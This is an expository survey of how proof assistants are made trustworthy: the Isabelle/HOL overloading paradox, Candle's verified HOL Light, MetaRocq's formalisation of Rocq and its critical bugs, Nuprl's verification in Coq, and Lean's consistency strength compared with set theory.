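Isabelle/HOL has a more liberal mechanism, which allows a constant to have separate definitions for different types. Users can then write + for numbers, matrices and polynomials and prove general theorems about all of them. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe how this mechanism led to a proof of False:

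1. Declare a constant c that may have any type, without defining it yet.
2. Define a new type T whose objects are True and c, where c has type bool. T has one object if c is True and two if c is False.
3. Define c, at type bool, as "T does not have exactly one object".

If c is True, then T has one object, so c is False. If c is False, then T has two objects, so c is True. Each definition looks harmless by itself, but T depends on c and c depends on T. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it followed dependencies only between constants, not through types.

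Kunčar and Popescu discovered the problem in 2014, and Isabelle2016 included a correction. Steven Obua had found an earlier problem of this kind in Isabelle2005, which accepted two definitions that together implied that a statement equals its own negation. Makarius Wenzel had argued in 1997 that overloading was safe, but without considering type definitions. Obua did consider them, but his proof sketch missed contradictions that pass through types. Wenzel's later repair, in the kernel from 2007, missed them too.

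Kunčar and Popescu then proved that the mechanism is consistent if no two definitions overlap and every chain of dependencies among constants and types ends. They call consistency a "crucial, but rather weak property", and later showed that definitions can be eliminated from proofs. HOL Light does not have overloading, so the contradiction never affected it. The usual set model of HOL's ten rules would not have revealed the fault, because all ten rules were sound.

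### From rules to machine code

CakeML is a programming language in the same family as OCaml. Its designers formally defined what every CakeML program does, and proved in HOL4 that the compiler preserves this behaviour. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) describes a verified version of HOL Light built using CakeML. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) sets out the verification proof, which has six links.

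1. Every theorem that HOL's rules can derive is valid in the set semantics. This is the soundness result of Kumar and colleagues.
2. Each function in the kernel follows the rules. Kumar and colleagues wrote the functions in HOL, staying close to HOL Light's OCaml code. They proved that if a function receives well-formed terms and derivable theorems, any theorem it returns is derivable. The function for ASSUME, for example, checks that its argument p has type bool before it returns {p} ⊢ p.
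3. The CakeML code for each function computes the same results. A tool translates the functions into CakeML and generates a proof of this for each one, which HOL4 checks.
4. Code outside the kernel cannot forge a theorem. Users of HOL Light write programs of their own while the prover is running, so the proof has to cover programs that nobody has written yet. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that as long as a program does not use the kernel's private constructors or its private output channel, every theorem in memory remains derivable.
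5. The interactive loop accepts only such programs. It reads the user's input, checks its types, compiles it to machine code and runs it. The proof shows that the loop never reaches a state in which CakeML's definition gives the program no meaning.
6. The machine code behaves like the source code. Abrahamsson and colleagues ran the CakeML compiler on the whole prover inside HOL4, and so obtained a theorem stating exactly which machine code it produces. By the compiler's correctness theorem, that code can do only what the source program can do, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

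The fourth link was difficult because CakeML's formal definition keeps almost no information about types while a program runs, so a kernel function might in principle receive something that is not a term. Abrahamsson and colleagues added a line to such functions that inspects the argument and then does nothing with it. In the formal definition, this line causes a type error if the argument has the wrong form. The compiler removes the line, so it adds no running time.

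The final theorem is about the program's output, because a proof only about objects in memory would not let a user trust what the program prints. A user can make any prover display the text "⊢ False", and HOL Light also lets users replace the code that displays theorems. Candle therefore has a separate channel that only the kernel can write to. Everything written there is the text of a theorem with the definitions and axioms it depends on, and the theorem follows from them by HOL's rules. The format is hard to read but unambiguous, so another program can recover the exact theorem from it.

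The list of definitions and axioms matters because Candle, like HOL Light, lets users add axioms. Someone could add False as an axiom and then print it as a theorem without violating Candle's guarantee, but a careful reader would see the axiom in the list.

### The trusted base

A person who relies on a theorem printed by Candle must still trust several things:

- the set theory, which means Zermelo's axioms including infinity, if the theorem is to be true of the ordinary numbers;
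- HOL4, which checked all six links and is not itself verified;
- the formal definitions in the final theorem, including those of HOL's rules, the output format and the behaviour of the processor;
- the assumption that the machine code is loaded correctly when the program starts;
- a small amount of C code for input and output, the C compiler that builds it, the operating system and the hardware;
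- the reader's own understanding of the printed theorem and of the definitions listed with it.

The C code is easy to overlook. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that users can redirect the kernel's output by editing a function in a C file before building the program. Someone could also edit that function to print something else, and the proof would not rule this out.

The list omits OCaml, the CakeML compiler, the code that reads and displays formulas, and all the proof-search tools. These are much larger than HOL Light's 400-line kernel, and HOL Light's users have to trust at least the OCaml implementation. Candle's trusted base could shrink further if Candle ran on a verified processor. A 2019 CakeML paper by Andreas Lööw and colleagues covers running compiled programs on one, but Candle itself runs on ordinary x86-64 Linux machines.

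Using HOL4 to verify a very similar prover may seem to replace the need to trust one prover with the need to trust another. Kumar and colleagues reply that HOL4 can export its proofs for independent programs to check. They also suggest replaying the proof in the verified prover itself, though they concede that a broken prover might pass this test.

The theorem guarantees only that everything Candle prints is derivable. It does not guarantee that Candle will find a proof or even accept a correct one, and a program that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Users have to judge from experience whether Candle is useful.

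### Speed and compatibility

Candle reads the same variant of OCaml syntax as HOL Light, and interactive proofs look nearly identical in the two systems. In 2022 it ran most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup and many from HOL Light's libraries. CakeML lacked some features of OCaml, such as record types and a comparison function that works on data of any type, so Abrahamsson and colleagues had to rewrite or omit parts of the code. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025), an extended account, gives the same guarantee for the machine code.

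Verification also made it safer to enlarge the kernel. HOL provers normally calculate by rewriting terms in many small steps. Even the number 5 is a term built from binary digits, Bit1(Bit0(Bit1(0))), and adding two numbers means applying equations to their digits one by one. Designers accept the slowness because a faster method would put more code in the kernel, where a mistake could make the prover unsound. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function to Candle's kernel that translates a term into a simpler form, calculates with the computer's own arithmetic and translates the answer back. They proved that the ordinary rules can derive every equation the function returns. In their tests it was several orders of magnitude faster than the older methods.

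*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) describes adding the same function, with minor changes, to HOL4, where it made one large calculation, running part of the CakeML compiler inside the logic, about ten times faster. The correctness proof covers the function in Candle, but HOL4's kernel still has no such proof.

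## Rocq's type theory and the MetaRocq project

Candle's proof covers a logic with ten rules. The proof assistant Rocq has a far larger logic, a type theory descended from the calculus of constructions. People have used Rocq to verify a C compiler and check a proof of the four-colour theorem. According to its changelog, Rocq was called Coq until version 9.0, released in March 2025. The MetaRocq project, renamed from MetaCoq soon afterwards, formalises Rocq inside Rocq. It is the largest attempt so far to verify a proof assistant's rules and checker within the assistant itself.

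### A critical bug a year

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code. *Coq Coq Codet!* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2019) reports that Rocq's had 18,000 in 2019, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) adds that a further 10,000 lines or so, in C, implement a virtual machine for fast calculation. Sozeau, who leads much of the work on MetaRocq, writes that in thirty years nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules that Rocq is supposed to implement. But at least once a year somebody reported a proof of False that the kernel accepted, usually because of a programming error or an unforeseen interaction between two features.

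Rocq's developers keep a public list of these critical bugs. Debian's copy, *critical-bugs.md*, covers versions 8.0 to 8.20 and describes 49 bugs that the developers had fixed and six that they had not. In one bug, the virtual machine could confuse two constructors of a type that had more than 256. In another, a routine that translates Rocq's names into OCaml's gave two different things the same name, so that True and False became identical. In a third, a simplification replaced the universe two levels above the lowest with the universe one level above the lowest.

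In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) thought that users were very unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident. They were more concerned that a malicious developer could use one to produce a fake proof that would be very hard to detect. However, one of the bugs is listed as exploitable by mistake. Enrico Tassi found it by running Rocq's separate checking program on a large mathematical library.

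### PCUIC

No complete and exact description of Rocq's rules existed when the project began. The reference manual was partly informal, and papers and theses described features one at a time, sometimes in versions that differed from the code. Sozeau and colleagues therefore had to write down the rules first. They call the result PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of (Co-)Inductive Constructions. PCUIC slightly simplifies Rocq's core language, and they proved it equivalent to a more literal description of that language.

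PCUIC has a hierarchy of universes Type₀, Type₁, Type₂, ..., like Martin-Löf's later theories, and a separate universe Prop of propositions. A judgement Γ ⊢ t : T means that t has type T if the variables have the types that Γ gives them. Four rules are enough to type the function that returns its argument unchanged:

- Each universe Typeᵢ has type Typeᵢ₊₁.
- A variable has the type that Γ gives it.
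- If A is a type, and t has type B whenever x has type A, then λ(x : A).t has type Π(x : A).B.
- If f has type Π(x : A).B and u has type A, then f(u) has type B with u in place of x.

The derivation runs as follows.

1. A : Type₀ ⊢ A : Type₀, by the rule for variables.
2. A : Type₀, x : A ⊢ x : A, by the same rule.
3. A : Type₀ ⊢ λ(x : A).x : Π(x : A).A, by the rule for functions, from lines 1 and 2.
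4. ⊢ Type₀ : Type₁, by the rule for universes.
5. ⊢ λ(A : Type₀).λ(x : A).x : Π(A : Type₀).Π(x : A).A, by the rule for functions, from lines 4 and 3.
6. The natural numbers N are a type in Type₀. Applying the function in line 5 to N therefore gives an expression of type Π(x : N).N, a function from numbers to numbers.

The function in line 5 cannot take its own type as an argument. A Π type normally belongs to the higher of the universes of its two parts. Here one part is Type₀, which belongs to Type₁, so the function's type belongs to Type₁ and not to Type₀. This is how the hierarchy blocks Girard's paradox. The rule is different for propositions. In PCUIC a statement of the form "for all x, B" is a proposition whenever B is, however large the range of x. If we replace Type₀ with Prop in the derivation, line 5 becomes a proof that every proposition implies itself, and this statement is one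 of the propositions it quantifies over. System F allows the same kind of quantification.

One more rule lets an expression have more than one type. If t has type A, B is a type and A ≤ B, then t also has type B. A ≤ B holds when A and B simplify to the same expression, except that some universes in A may be lower than those in B. So N has type Type₁ as well as Type₀. If Vec(n) is the type of lists of n numbers, any list of type Vec(2 + 1) also has type Vec(3), because 2 + 1 simplifies to 3. A type checker for Rocq therefore has to simplify the expressions in types, and these can include any program that a user can write in Rocq.

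Users can also define types by listing their constructors, as with zero and successor for N, and define functions on such types by cases and by recursion. Recursion needs a restriction. If a user could define a function f from N to False by f(n) = f(n), every part of the definition would have the right type, and f(0) would be a proof of False. Rocq's kernel therefore contains a guard checker, which accepts a recursive definition only if it can verify that every recursive call has a smaller argument.

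### The theorems and what they contribute

MetaRocq represents PCUIC's expressions and typing derivations as data in Rocq and proves theorems about them. Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025), in *MetaRocq*, give the size of each part:

| Part | Lines of code | What it adds to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Template-Rocq | 20,000 | Links Rocq's own expressions to their representation as data |
| Theory of PCUIC | 150,000 | Shows that the rules behave as their designers intended |
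| Type checker | 20,000 | Decides whether the rules give an expression a certain type |
| Erasure | 45,000 | Turns a checked expression into an untyped program with the same results |
| Extraction to OCaml | 20,000 | Turns the untyped program into OCaml code |

The whole project grew from a little over 50,000 lines in 2020 to about 250,000 in September 2025. Gitpedia's *Metarocq*, which copies the project's own description, gives a figure of about 300,000 lines of Rocq by mid-2026.

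**Confluence** means that if an expression t can be simplified in different ways to u and v, then u and v can both be simplified to some common expression. Suppose f(x) is x + x. Then f(1 + 1) becomes (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) if one applies f first, and f(2) if one adds first. Applying f first means that 1 + 1 must be computed twice instead of once, so a proof that matches single steps with single steps fails. MetaRocq uses a method that goes back to Tait and Martin-Löf, which allows several parts of an expression to be simplified in one combined step. It defines ρ(t) as the result of simplifying everything in t that is ready to be simplified. If t simplifies to u in one combined step, then u simplifies to ρ(t) in one more. The same holds for v, so u and v both simplify to ρ(t). PCUIC also has local definitions, whose contents can be simplified while an expression refers to them, so the proof simplifies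 the definitions along with the expression.

Confluence lets a checker compare two types by simplifying both and checking whether the results match, without trying every sequence of steps between them. It also implies that two function types can match only if their parts match, and that a function type never matches a universe or a type such as N.

**Preservation of types** means that a term of type T still has type T after it is simplified. Without it, a proof of one statement might simplify to something that proves another statement, or nothing. The main case is an application (λ(x : A).t)(u). The application has a type because the function has some type Π(x : A′).B and u has type A′. To substitute u for x in t, one must know that u also has type A, the type that the function's definition gives x. To show this, MetaRocq needs the fact that function types match only if their parts do.

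The theorem excludes some uses of coinductive types, whose objects can be infinite, such as endless streams of numbers. Rocq's developers know that its older form of these types breaks preservation, so Sozeau restricted the theorem to derivations that do not analyse such objects by cases in a way that makes the type of the result depend on the object. A newer form of coinductive types does not have this problem.

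An expression's **principal type** is the smallest of its types. For example, N has type Type₀, Type₁ and so on, and its principal type is Type₀. MetaRocq proves that every expression with a type has a principal type T, with T ≤ U for every other type U it has. A program can therefore check that t has type U by working out t's principal type T and testing whether T ≤ U. Meven Lennon-Bertrand reorganised the typing rules to match this procedure, so that some rules find an expression's type and others check a type that is already given. The new rules are equivalent to the original ones and made several proofs easy, including the proof that removing an unused variable from Γ never changes an expression's types.

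**The type checker** relies on these results. To compare two types, it simplifies each just enough to expose its outermost form. If both are function types, it then compares their parts in the same way. It returns either a proof that the types match or a proof that they do not, so its correctness needs no separate argument. The 2020 checker was sound, meaning that any term it accepts has the given type under PCUIC's rules. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, added a proof of completeness, meaning that the checker also accepts everything the rules allow.

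The attempt to prove completeness uncovered a mistake in Rocq's rule for definitions by cases, although completeness itself does not protect against false theorems. The rule required two universe levels to be equal where it should have allowed one to be lower, and it compared some parameters that did not necessarily have the same type. As a result, an expression that Rocq accepted could simplify to one that Rocq rejected, which violates preservation. Sozeau noticed the mistake while trying to decide which parts of the rule were inputs and which were outputs. Rocq's developers changed the kernel's representation of such definitions in version 8.14.

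**Erasure** turns an expression into an untyped program by replacing types and proofs, which do not affect the result, with a dummy symbol. MetaRocq includes a proof that if a well-typed expression evaluates to some value, the erased program evaluates to a corresponding value. For an expression of type N, the two values are the same number. A type checker written in Rocq must be translated this way to run at a reasonable speed. The first attempt to translate MetaRocq's checker used Rocq's unverified tool and failed because OCaml rejected the generated code. Later work extended the proof to the generation of OCaml code.

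Users can now run the verified checker with a single command in Rocq, but Rocq's unverified kernel still checks all their proofs by default. Nor does MetaRocq have a theorem about machine code as Candle does. In 2024 Sozeau and colleagues still described the verified extraction of a safe checker as something their work would make possible in the future. Combining MetaRocq with two other verified compilers, CertiCoq and CompCert, is one way to reach assembly code. (Not every addition to the pipeline has a proof. MetaRocq's release notes of March 2026 announce an unverified phase that can replace a type such as N by a faster implementation.)

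### From trusted code to trusted theory

MetaRocq assumes as an axiom that PCUIC is normalising, meaning that simplification always ends, and derives consistency from this, as Martin-Löf did. Because the axiom implies consistency, Rocq cannot prove it for its whole theory, by Gödel's second theorem, unless Rocq is inconsistent. According to Sozeau, the most one can hope for is to prove the consistency of the theory with n universes in the theory with n + 1.

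The checker uses the axiom to show that its comparison of types always ends. In 2020, it also relied on the assumptions that types are preserved and that unused variables do not matter. Sozeau and colleagues were still working on proofs of both, which are now complete.

The other large assumption concerns the guard checker. MetaRocq represents it as an unspecified function that accepts or rejects each recursive definition, and assumes that renaming variables, substituting for them or simplifying the definition does not change the result. MetaRocq does not directly assume that accepted definitions terminate, but the normalisation axiom covers expressions that contain them. If the guard checker accepts a function that runs forever, the axiom is false for the theory that Rocq implements.

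Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. Instead of trusting the tens of thousands of lines of OCaml and C in Rocq's kernel, a user of the verified checker has to trust about 1,000 lines that define typing and simplification. The user also has to trust normalisation and the guard checker. People can read the 1,000 lines, compare them with the literature, and test the definitions by running the checker on existing proofs. In 2021 the checker could check the basic files of a library for homotopy type theory, but most of Rocq's standard library used features that it did not support.

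Users rely on more than the trusted theory base, because Rocq's unverified kernel checked MetaRocq's proofs and a bug there could have let through a false lemma. One of the project's own proofs apparently passed only because of a fault in Rocq's guard checker, which MetaRocq does not verify. The MetaRocq release for Rocq 9.0.1 followed corrections to the guard checker, and its notes list the entry "Fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker". The proof could be repaired. Harrison answered the same worry about HOL Light by arguing that an unknown bug would be unlikely to turn up in exactly the proof of correctness. That argument is less persuasive for a proof of 150,000 lines.

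### Is the theory consistent?

MetaRocq does not prove that PCUIC is consistent, so support for its consistency comes from other work. Bruno Barras formalised a large fragment of Rocq's theory in Rocq and proved that simplification always terminates in that fragment. His proof assumes an intuitionistic form of ZF with inaccessible cardinals. In 2017 Amin Timany and Sozeau gave a set-theoretic consistency proof, on paper, for a theory closer to Rocq's current one. That theory includes universe polymorphism, which lets users state a theorem once for all levels, and extends the relation ≤ to types that users define.

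Timany and Sozeau's theory still differs slightly from PCUIC. It treats equality between expressions as a judgement with its own typing rules, whereas PCUIC compares raw expressions by simplifying them. Its user-defined types have no parameters. It also replaces free recursion with eliminators, which are fixed schemes that come with each type. The eliminator for N takes a value for 0 and a way to get from the value for n to the value for n + 1, and produces a function on all natural numbers. Such functions obviously terminate, so the theory doesn't need a guard checker.

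That last difference has already made one axiom inconsistent with Rocq. The axiom, propositional extensionality, is that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. It is true in Benjamin Werner's model of a version of Rocq's theory, but in December 2013 Rocq users found that it led to a contradiction in the actual system. Anand and Rahli (2014) explain in *Towards a formally verified proof assistant* that Werner's theory allowed only structural recursion, in which every call is on a direct part of the argument, while Rocq's guard checker seemed to accept more. The model was correct for the theory on paper, but it did not justify the guard checker in the code. Rocq's developers corrected the checker, and in version 9.1 (September 2025) they corrected another fault in it that made the same axiom inconsistent.

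### Where the bugs are

The newest release of MetaRocq is version 1.5.1 for Rocq 9.2, which Anand, Annenkov and colleagues (2026), in *package rocq-metarocq*, published on 16 June 2026. MetaRocq leaves out several features of Rocq:

- η-conversion, the rule that f is the same as λx.f(x);
- template polymorphism, an older and more fragile way of reusing a type at several universe levels;
- the module system, which lets users write a development that depends on unspecified components and fill them in later;
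- the virtual machine and the compiler to native code, which Rocq can use for fast calculation;
- SProp, a universe of propositions all of whose proofs count as equal, along with rewrite rules and sort polymorphism, which were still under development in late 2025.

The project's description in mid-2026 still excludes η-conversion and template polymorphism. The omissions can be compared with the places where critical bugs have occurred. This table counts the 49 fixed bugs in the official list up to version 8.20, under the list's own headings:

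| Location | Fixed bugs | Does MetaRocq cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that simplify and compare expressions | 19 | Mostly not; it verifies one algorithm of its own and omits Rocq's two fast ones |
| Universes | 7 | In part; at least three bugs involve template polymorphism |
| Typing rules | 6 | In part; two bugs are in the guard checker |
| Axioms in Rocq's libraries | 6 | No |
| Module system | 5 | No |
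| Primitive projections (access to the fields of a record) | 3 | In part; two bugs concern the guard checker |
| Other | 3 | No |

Most of the bugs are thus in parts of Rocq that MetaRocq does not model. The verified checker would have avoided some of the rest, such as a missing substitution in the rule for definitions by cases, because a checker with that mistake could not have been proved sound.

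Newer bugs are even more concentrated, mostly in the guard checker. Of the five kernel corrections in version 9.1 that mention an inconsistency, four concern the guard checker, including the one about propositional extensionality, and the fifth concerns modules. In one case the checker ignored some of a function's arguments when looking for forbidden recursive calls. In another it did not check nested definitions by cases thoroughly enough. Version 9.2, in March 2026, corrected the guard checker again, this time for nested recursive functions. The guard checker has only about 1,000 lines, a small fraction of the kernel. MetaRocq's theorems apply to the system only if the guard checker is right, and its recent record is worse than that of any part the theorems cover.

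These counts depend on where people have looked. The fast calculation programs contain many low-level operations that are easy to get wrong, but someone searching for a contradiction may also return to a component that has failed before. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude to look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean, and in July Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026). Bugs that no user would meet by accident now matter more than they did when Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020, since a program can try many more unnatural combinations of features than a person can.

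Thomas Lamiaux, Yannick Forster, Sozeau and Nicolas Tabareau are writing the guard checker in Rocq and working to justify it. If they succeed, MetaRocq will no longer have to treat it as a black box. They still could not prove in Rocq that every function it accepts terminates, because that would require proving normalisation, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But they could prove, for example, that each accepted function can be rewritten with eliminators, which would connect the code to theories that already have models.

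### Nuprl in Coq

A proof assistant's logic can also serve as a metatheory for verifying a different logic. In 2014 Abhishek Anand and Vincent Rahli used this approach to verify the logic of Nuprl, a proof assistant developed at Cornell University. They did so because Nuprl's developers had at least once added an inconsistent rule, even after long discussions about whether it was valid.

Nuprl's type theory differs a good deal from Rocq's. It starts with untyped programs and then specifies which belong to which types. In Coq, Anand and Rahli define each Nuprl type by a relation that determines which programs count as equal members of it. For example, the programs 1 and 3 are different members of the integers but equal members of the integers modulo 2. The type "a = b in A" has a member exactly when the relation for A makes a and b equal, so "0 = 1 in the integers" has none.

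They then proved in Coq that Nuprl's typing rules are valid for this interpretation. If Nuprl could derive 0 = 1, Coq could therefore prove that an empty type has a member, so Nuprl is consistent if Coq is. The argument has the same form as a relative consistency proof between set theories. It does not need a normalisation axiom, because it uses Coq to prove the consistency of another system rather than its own.

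Nuprl has its own hierarchy of universes. Anand and Rahli suggest that two equally strong theories could support each other in stages, with the first i universes of either one modelled in the first i + 1 of the other. Gödel's theorem would still apply, since each stage assumes a higher one. But they expect this method to catch more mistakes than verifying a system in itself, provided the two theories and their implementations are not too similar. Through their own formalisation, they found at least one minor mistake in a published extension of Nuprl and repaired it with help from the person who had proposed the extension.

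## Lean's type theory measured against set theory

Lean's logic, like Rocq's, descends from the calculus of constructions. MetaRocq derives the consistency of Rocq's theory from the assumption that simplification always ends, but in Lean simplification can go on forever. Logicians therefore support Lean's consistency by comparing Lean with set theory. A model of Lean inside a set theory shows that Lean's consistency strength is no greater than that theory's, and an interpretation of the set theory in Lean shows that it is no less.

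### Lean's rules

Like Rocq, Lean has a universe Prop, whose propositions can quantify over types of any size, and a hierarchy of universes Type₀, Type₁, Type₂, and so on.

Users define new types by listing constructors, and Lean generates an eliminator, called a recursor, for each type. Its kernel therefore needs no guard checker. Lean rejects some type definitions, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives the example of a type T with a constructor that turns each function from T to {0, 1} into a different object of T. These functions correspond to the subsets of T, so T would have at least as many objects as subsets, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

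Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose a function could take a proof of "some number exists" and return the number used in the proof. One proof uses 0 and another uses 1, but the two proofs are equal, so 0 would equal 1. Lean therefore lets functions extract data from a proof only when the definition of the proposition allows at most one proof. Accessibility is one such proposition. An object is accessible under a relation < if everything below it is accessible. Lean allows a function to call itself on smaller and smaller objects as long as the starting object is accessible.

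Lean's standard library adds three axioms to these rules:

- Propositional extensionality: two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- Quotients: for any relation r on a type, there is a type in which objects related by r become equal. (The kernel supplies the type itself, and the axiom supplies the equality.)
- Choice: a function takes a proof that a type has an object and returns an object of that type.

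Choice does not bring back the contradiction about 0 and 1, because it returns the same number for both proofs.

Excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is true or false, follows from these axioms. Given a proposition p, choice picks a number u with the property "x = 0 or p" and a number v with the property "x = 1 or p". Then either p holds, or u is 0 and v is 1. If p holds, the two properties are equivalent and therefore, by propositional extensionality, equal, so choice picks the same number for both. In the second case u and v differ, so p is false. Park (2026), in *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory*, proved that choice alone is not enough, using a model in which each proposition becomes true at some stage or never. In this model, two propositions that become true at different stages are eventually equivalent but not equal.

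### Types as sets

In *Type theory of Lean*, Carneiro (2019) announced a master's thesis that includes a model of Lean's theory in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. As in the standard model of HOL, types become sets and their objects become members of those sets. Lean's universes are types too, so the model also needs sets for them.

| In Lean | In the model |
|---|---|
| A false proposition | The empty set ∅ |
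| A true proposition | {•}, where • is a fixed object |
| Any proof | • |
| Prop | {∅, {•}} |
| The type of functions from A to B | The set of all functions from the set for A to the set for B |
| Typeₙ | V_κ, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal, with a larger κ for each n |

V_κ is level κ of the hierarchy of sets in ordinary set theory. Propositional extensionality holds in the model because all true propositions are interpreted as one set and all false propositions as another. The axiom of choice holds because ZFC includes it.

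Lean treats the proposition "p(x) for all x of type A" as a function type, but the model has to interpret it as ∅ or {•} rather than a set of functions. The model uses {•} if p(x) is true for every x and ∅ otherwise. Carneiro therefore had to show that no expression is a proposition under one derivation and an ordinary type under another. The thesis did so with a theorem called unique typing, which states that any two types of the same expression are equal.

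The universes need inaccessible cardinals because they are closed under so many operations. Let B(0) be the type of natural numbers, and let B(n + 1) be the type of all properties of objects of B(n). Each B(n) belongs to Type₀, and the level V_{ω+ω} contains a set for each of them. But Type₀ must also contain the type of all sequences whose nth term is an object of B(n), and the set of these sequences lies outside V_{ω+ω}. More generally, if A is in Type₀ and B assigns a type in Type₀ to each object of A, then Type₀ must contain the type of functions that take each a in A to an object of B(a). So the height κ of the universe can't be the limit of a family of smaller heights indexed by a member of the universe. κ must also be larger than the power set of any set smaller than κ. An uncountable κ with these two properties is inaccessible.

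The soundness theorem states that if an expression e has type A in Lean, and there are enough inaccessible cardinals, then the set that interprets e is a member of the set that interprets A. The set that interprets False is empty, so no expression can prove False. The number of cardinals needed depends on the derivation, which uses only finitely many universes.

### Sets as trees

The model shows that ZFC with inaccessible cardinals is strong enough to support Lean, but it doesn't show that Lean needs anything so strong. Showing that requires interpreting set theory in Lean. In 1978, Peter Aczel published a way to represent sets as trees, and in 1997 Werner applied it to the calculus of inductive constructions.

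A tree has one branch for each member of the set, possibly with repetitions. In type theory, SET is the type with a single constructor, sup, which takes a type A from a chosen universe and a function f from A to SET. The result is a tree with a branch f(a) for each a of type A. Equality and membership then have these definitions:

- Trees x and y are equal as sets if every branch of x is equal as a set to some branch of y, and every branch of y to some branch of x.
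- x is a member of y if x is equal as a set to some branch of y.

The tree with no branches represents the empty set. A tree with one branch leading to the empty set represents {∅}, and so does a tree with two such branches.

Most ZFC axioms are easy to check. Separation keeps the branches whose sets have a given property. The power set of sup(A, f) has one branch for each property of objects of A, and that branch leads to the tree that keeps only the branches of sup(A, f) with that property. Because Prop is small, these properties form a type in the same universe as A.

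Replacement is harder. Suppose a relation φ assigns exactly one set y to each branch f(a). Building the tree of all these y's requires a function from A to SET, but φ provides only a proof that each y exists. Lean does not let functions extract y from such a proof, but the axiom of choice supplies the function.

A larger universe also gives inaccessible cardinals. The type of all trees built in a smaller universe can index the branches of a single tree in the larger one, and the resulting set serves as V_κ for an inaccessible κ. According to Bresolin and Mamino, Werner showed that n + 2 universes are enough to interpret ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

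Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes the tree construction, which the Lean community's *A model of ZFC* documents. *ZFLean* (Trélat, 2026) provides tools for doing ordinary mathematics inside this model and for moving results between its numbers and Lean's.

### How strong Lean is

ZFCₙ is ZFC plus the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. A proof of False in Lean would use only finitely many universes, so the set model would turn it into a contradiction in some ZFCₙ. Conversely, the tree coding would turn a contradiction in any ZFCₙ into a proof of False in Lean. Lean is therefore consistent if and only if every ZFCₙ is. The two translations do not match universes and cardinals one for one, but this does not affect the result because Lean has infinitely many universes and there is a ZFCₙ for every n.

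"Infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" has to mean this list of separate axioms, and I'll write ZFC∞ for ZFC with the list. The single axiom "for every n, there are n inaccessible cardinals" is stronger. With it, one can prove for all n at once that ZFCₙ has a model and is therefore consistent. A contradiction in ZFC∞ would use only finitely many of its axioms, so one can also prove that ZFC∞ is consistent, and hence that Lean is. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

 

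### The same theorems about numbers

Equiconsistent systems can prove different things, as ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) do. But in October 2026 Bresolin and Mamino showed that Lean and ZFC∞ prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic. These sentences quantify over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. In Lean, the variables range over objects of type Nat and sets of those objects. In set theory, they range over elements and subsets of ω, the usual set of natural numbers.

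The proof from set theory to Lean has three steps.

1. Suppose ZFC∞ proves a sentence φ. The proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about inaccessible cardinals, so by Werner's coding Lean proves that φ holds for trees.
2. Define by recursion which trees represent each object of Nat. Up to equality as sets, this matches Nat with the natural numbers among the trees, and sets of objects of Nat with sets of those trees. The matching respects addition and multiplication.
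3. By induction on the way φ is built from its parts, φ holds for the trees exactly if it holds for Nat. So Lean proves φ.

The other direction uses Carneiro's model. If Lean proves φ, then some ZFCₙ proves that the set that interprets φ has a member, so φ is true in the model. The model's version of Nat matches ω, again with the same addition and multiplication, and its sets of numbers correspond to all the subsets of ω. So φ is true of ω, and ZFC∞ proves φ. Bresolin and Mamino checked the first direction in Lean, apart from Werner's result, and proved the second on paper.

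Second-order arithmetic covers much mathematics beyond the whole numbers, because a set of whole numbers can encode a real number or a continuous function. But it cannot quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers, so the theorem does not cover the continuum hypothesis, which concerns arbitrary sets of reals.

The argument also suggests a way to translate Lean proofs into set theory. This would require formalising Carneiro's model in a system such as Isabelle/ZF, which Bresolin and Mamino call nontrivial. Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp built a similar translator from Isabelle/HOL to Isabelle/ZF in 2010.

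The logician Harvey Friedman wants Lean to produce such translations routinely. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a message of 10 October in which Friedman accepts that Lean may use a friendlier format internally, but insists that "upon certifying correctness, it must export a primitive notation ZFC proof". Friedman would also allow the list of axioms about inaccessible cardinals. Friedman had already argued for set theory as the basis of proof assistants in *Harrison Advocates ZFC (tweaked)* (2018).

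theHigherGeometer answered the message with a row of laughing faces, but the proposal has a real advantage. A reader of an exported proof would not have to trust Lean's kernel or the translator, only a small checker for ZFC and the translated statement. The cost would be length. Primitive notation has no symbols except membership, equality and the logical ones, so every definition in Mathlib would have to be written out in full.

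### Two universes without choice

The tree coding needs choice only for replacement. Without choice, Lean with two universes and excluded middle still interprets Zermelo's set theory, and it was natural to expect it to be much weaker than ZF. Michael Rathjen had shown that a related type theory, with one universe, Aczel's trees and a Prop like Lean's, is much weaker than ZF.

In September, Carneiro (2026) proved in *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* that the expectation was wrong. Lean's type theory, restricted to the universes Prop, Type₀ and Type₁ and with excluded middle as its only axiom, proves that ZF is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this restricted type theory is consistent, and no model of the type theory can be built in ZF.

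To prove replacement, it is enough to bound the ranks of the sets y that φ assigns. The rank of a set is an ordinal that measures how deeply its members are nested. Given a bound, separation picks out the required y's. Bounding the ranks is difficult because φ only describes them, while a tree has to be built from data. Carneiro's proof uses recursion on accessibility to turn the descriptions into data.

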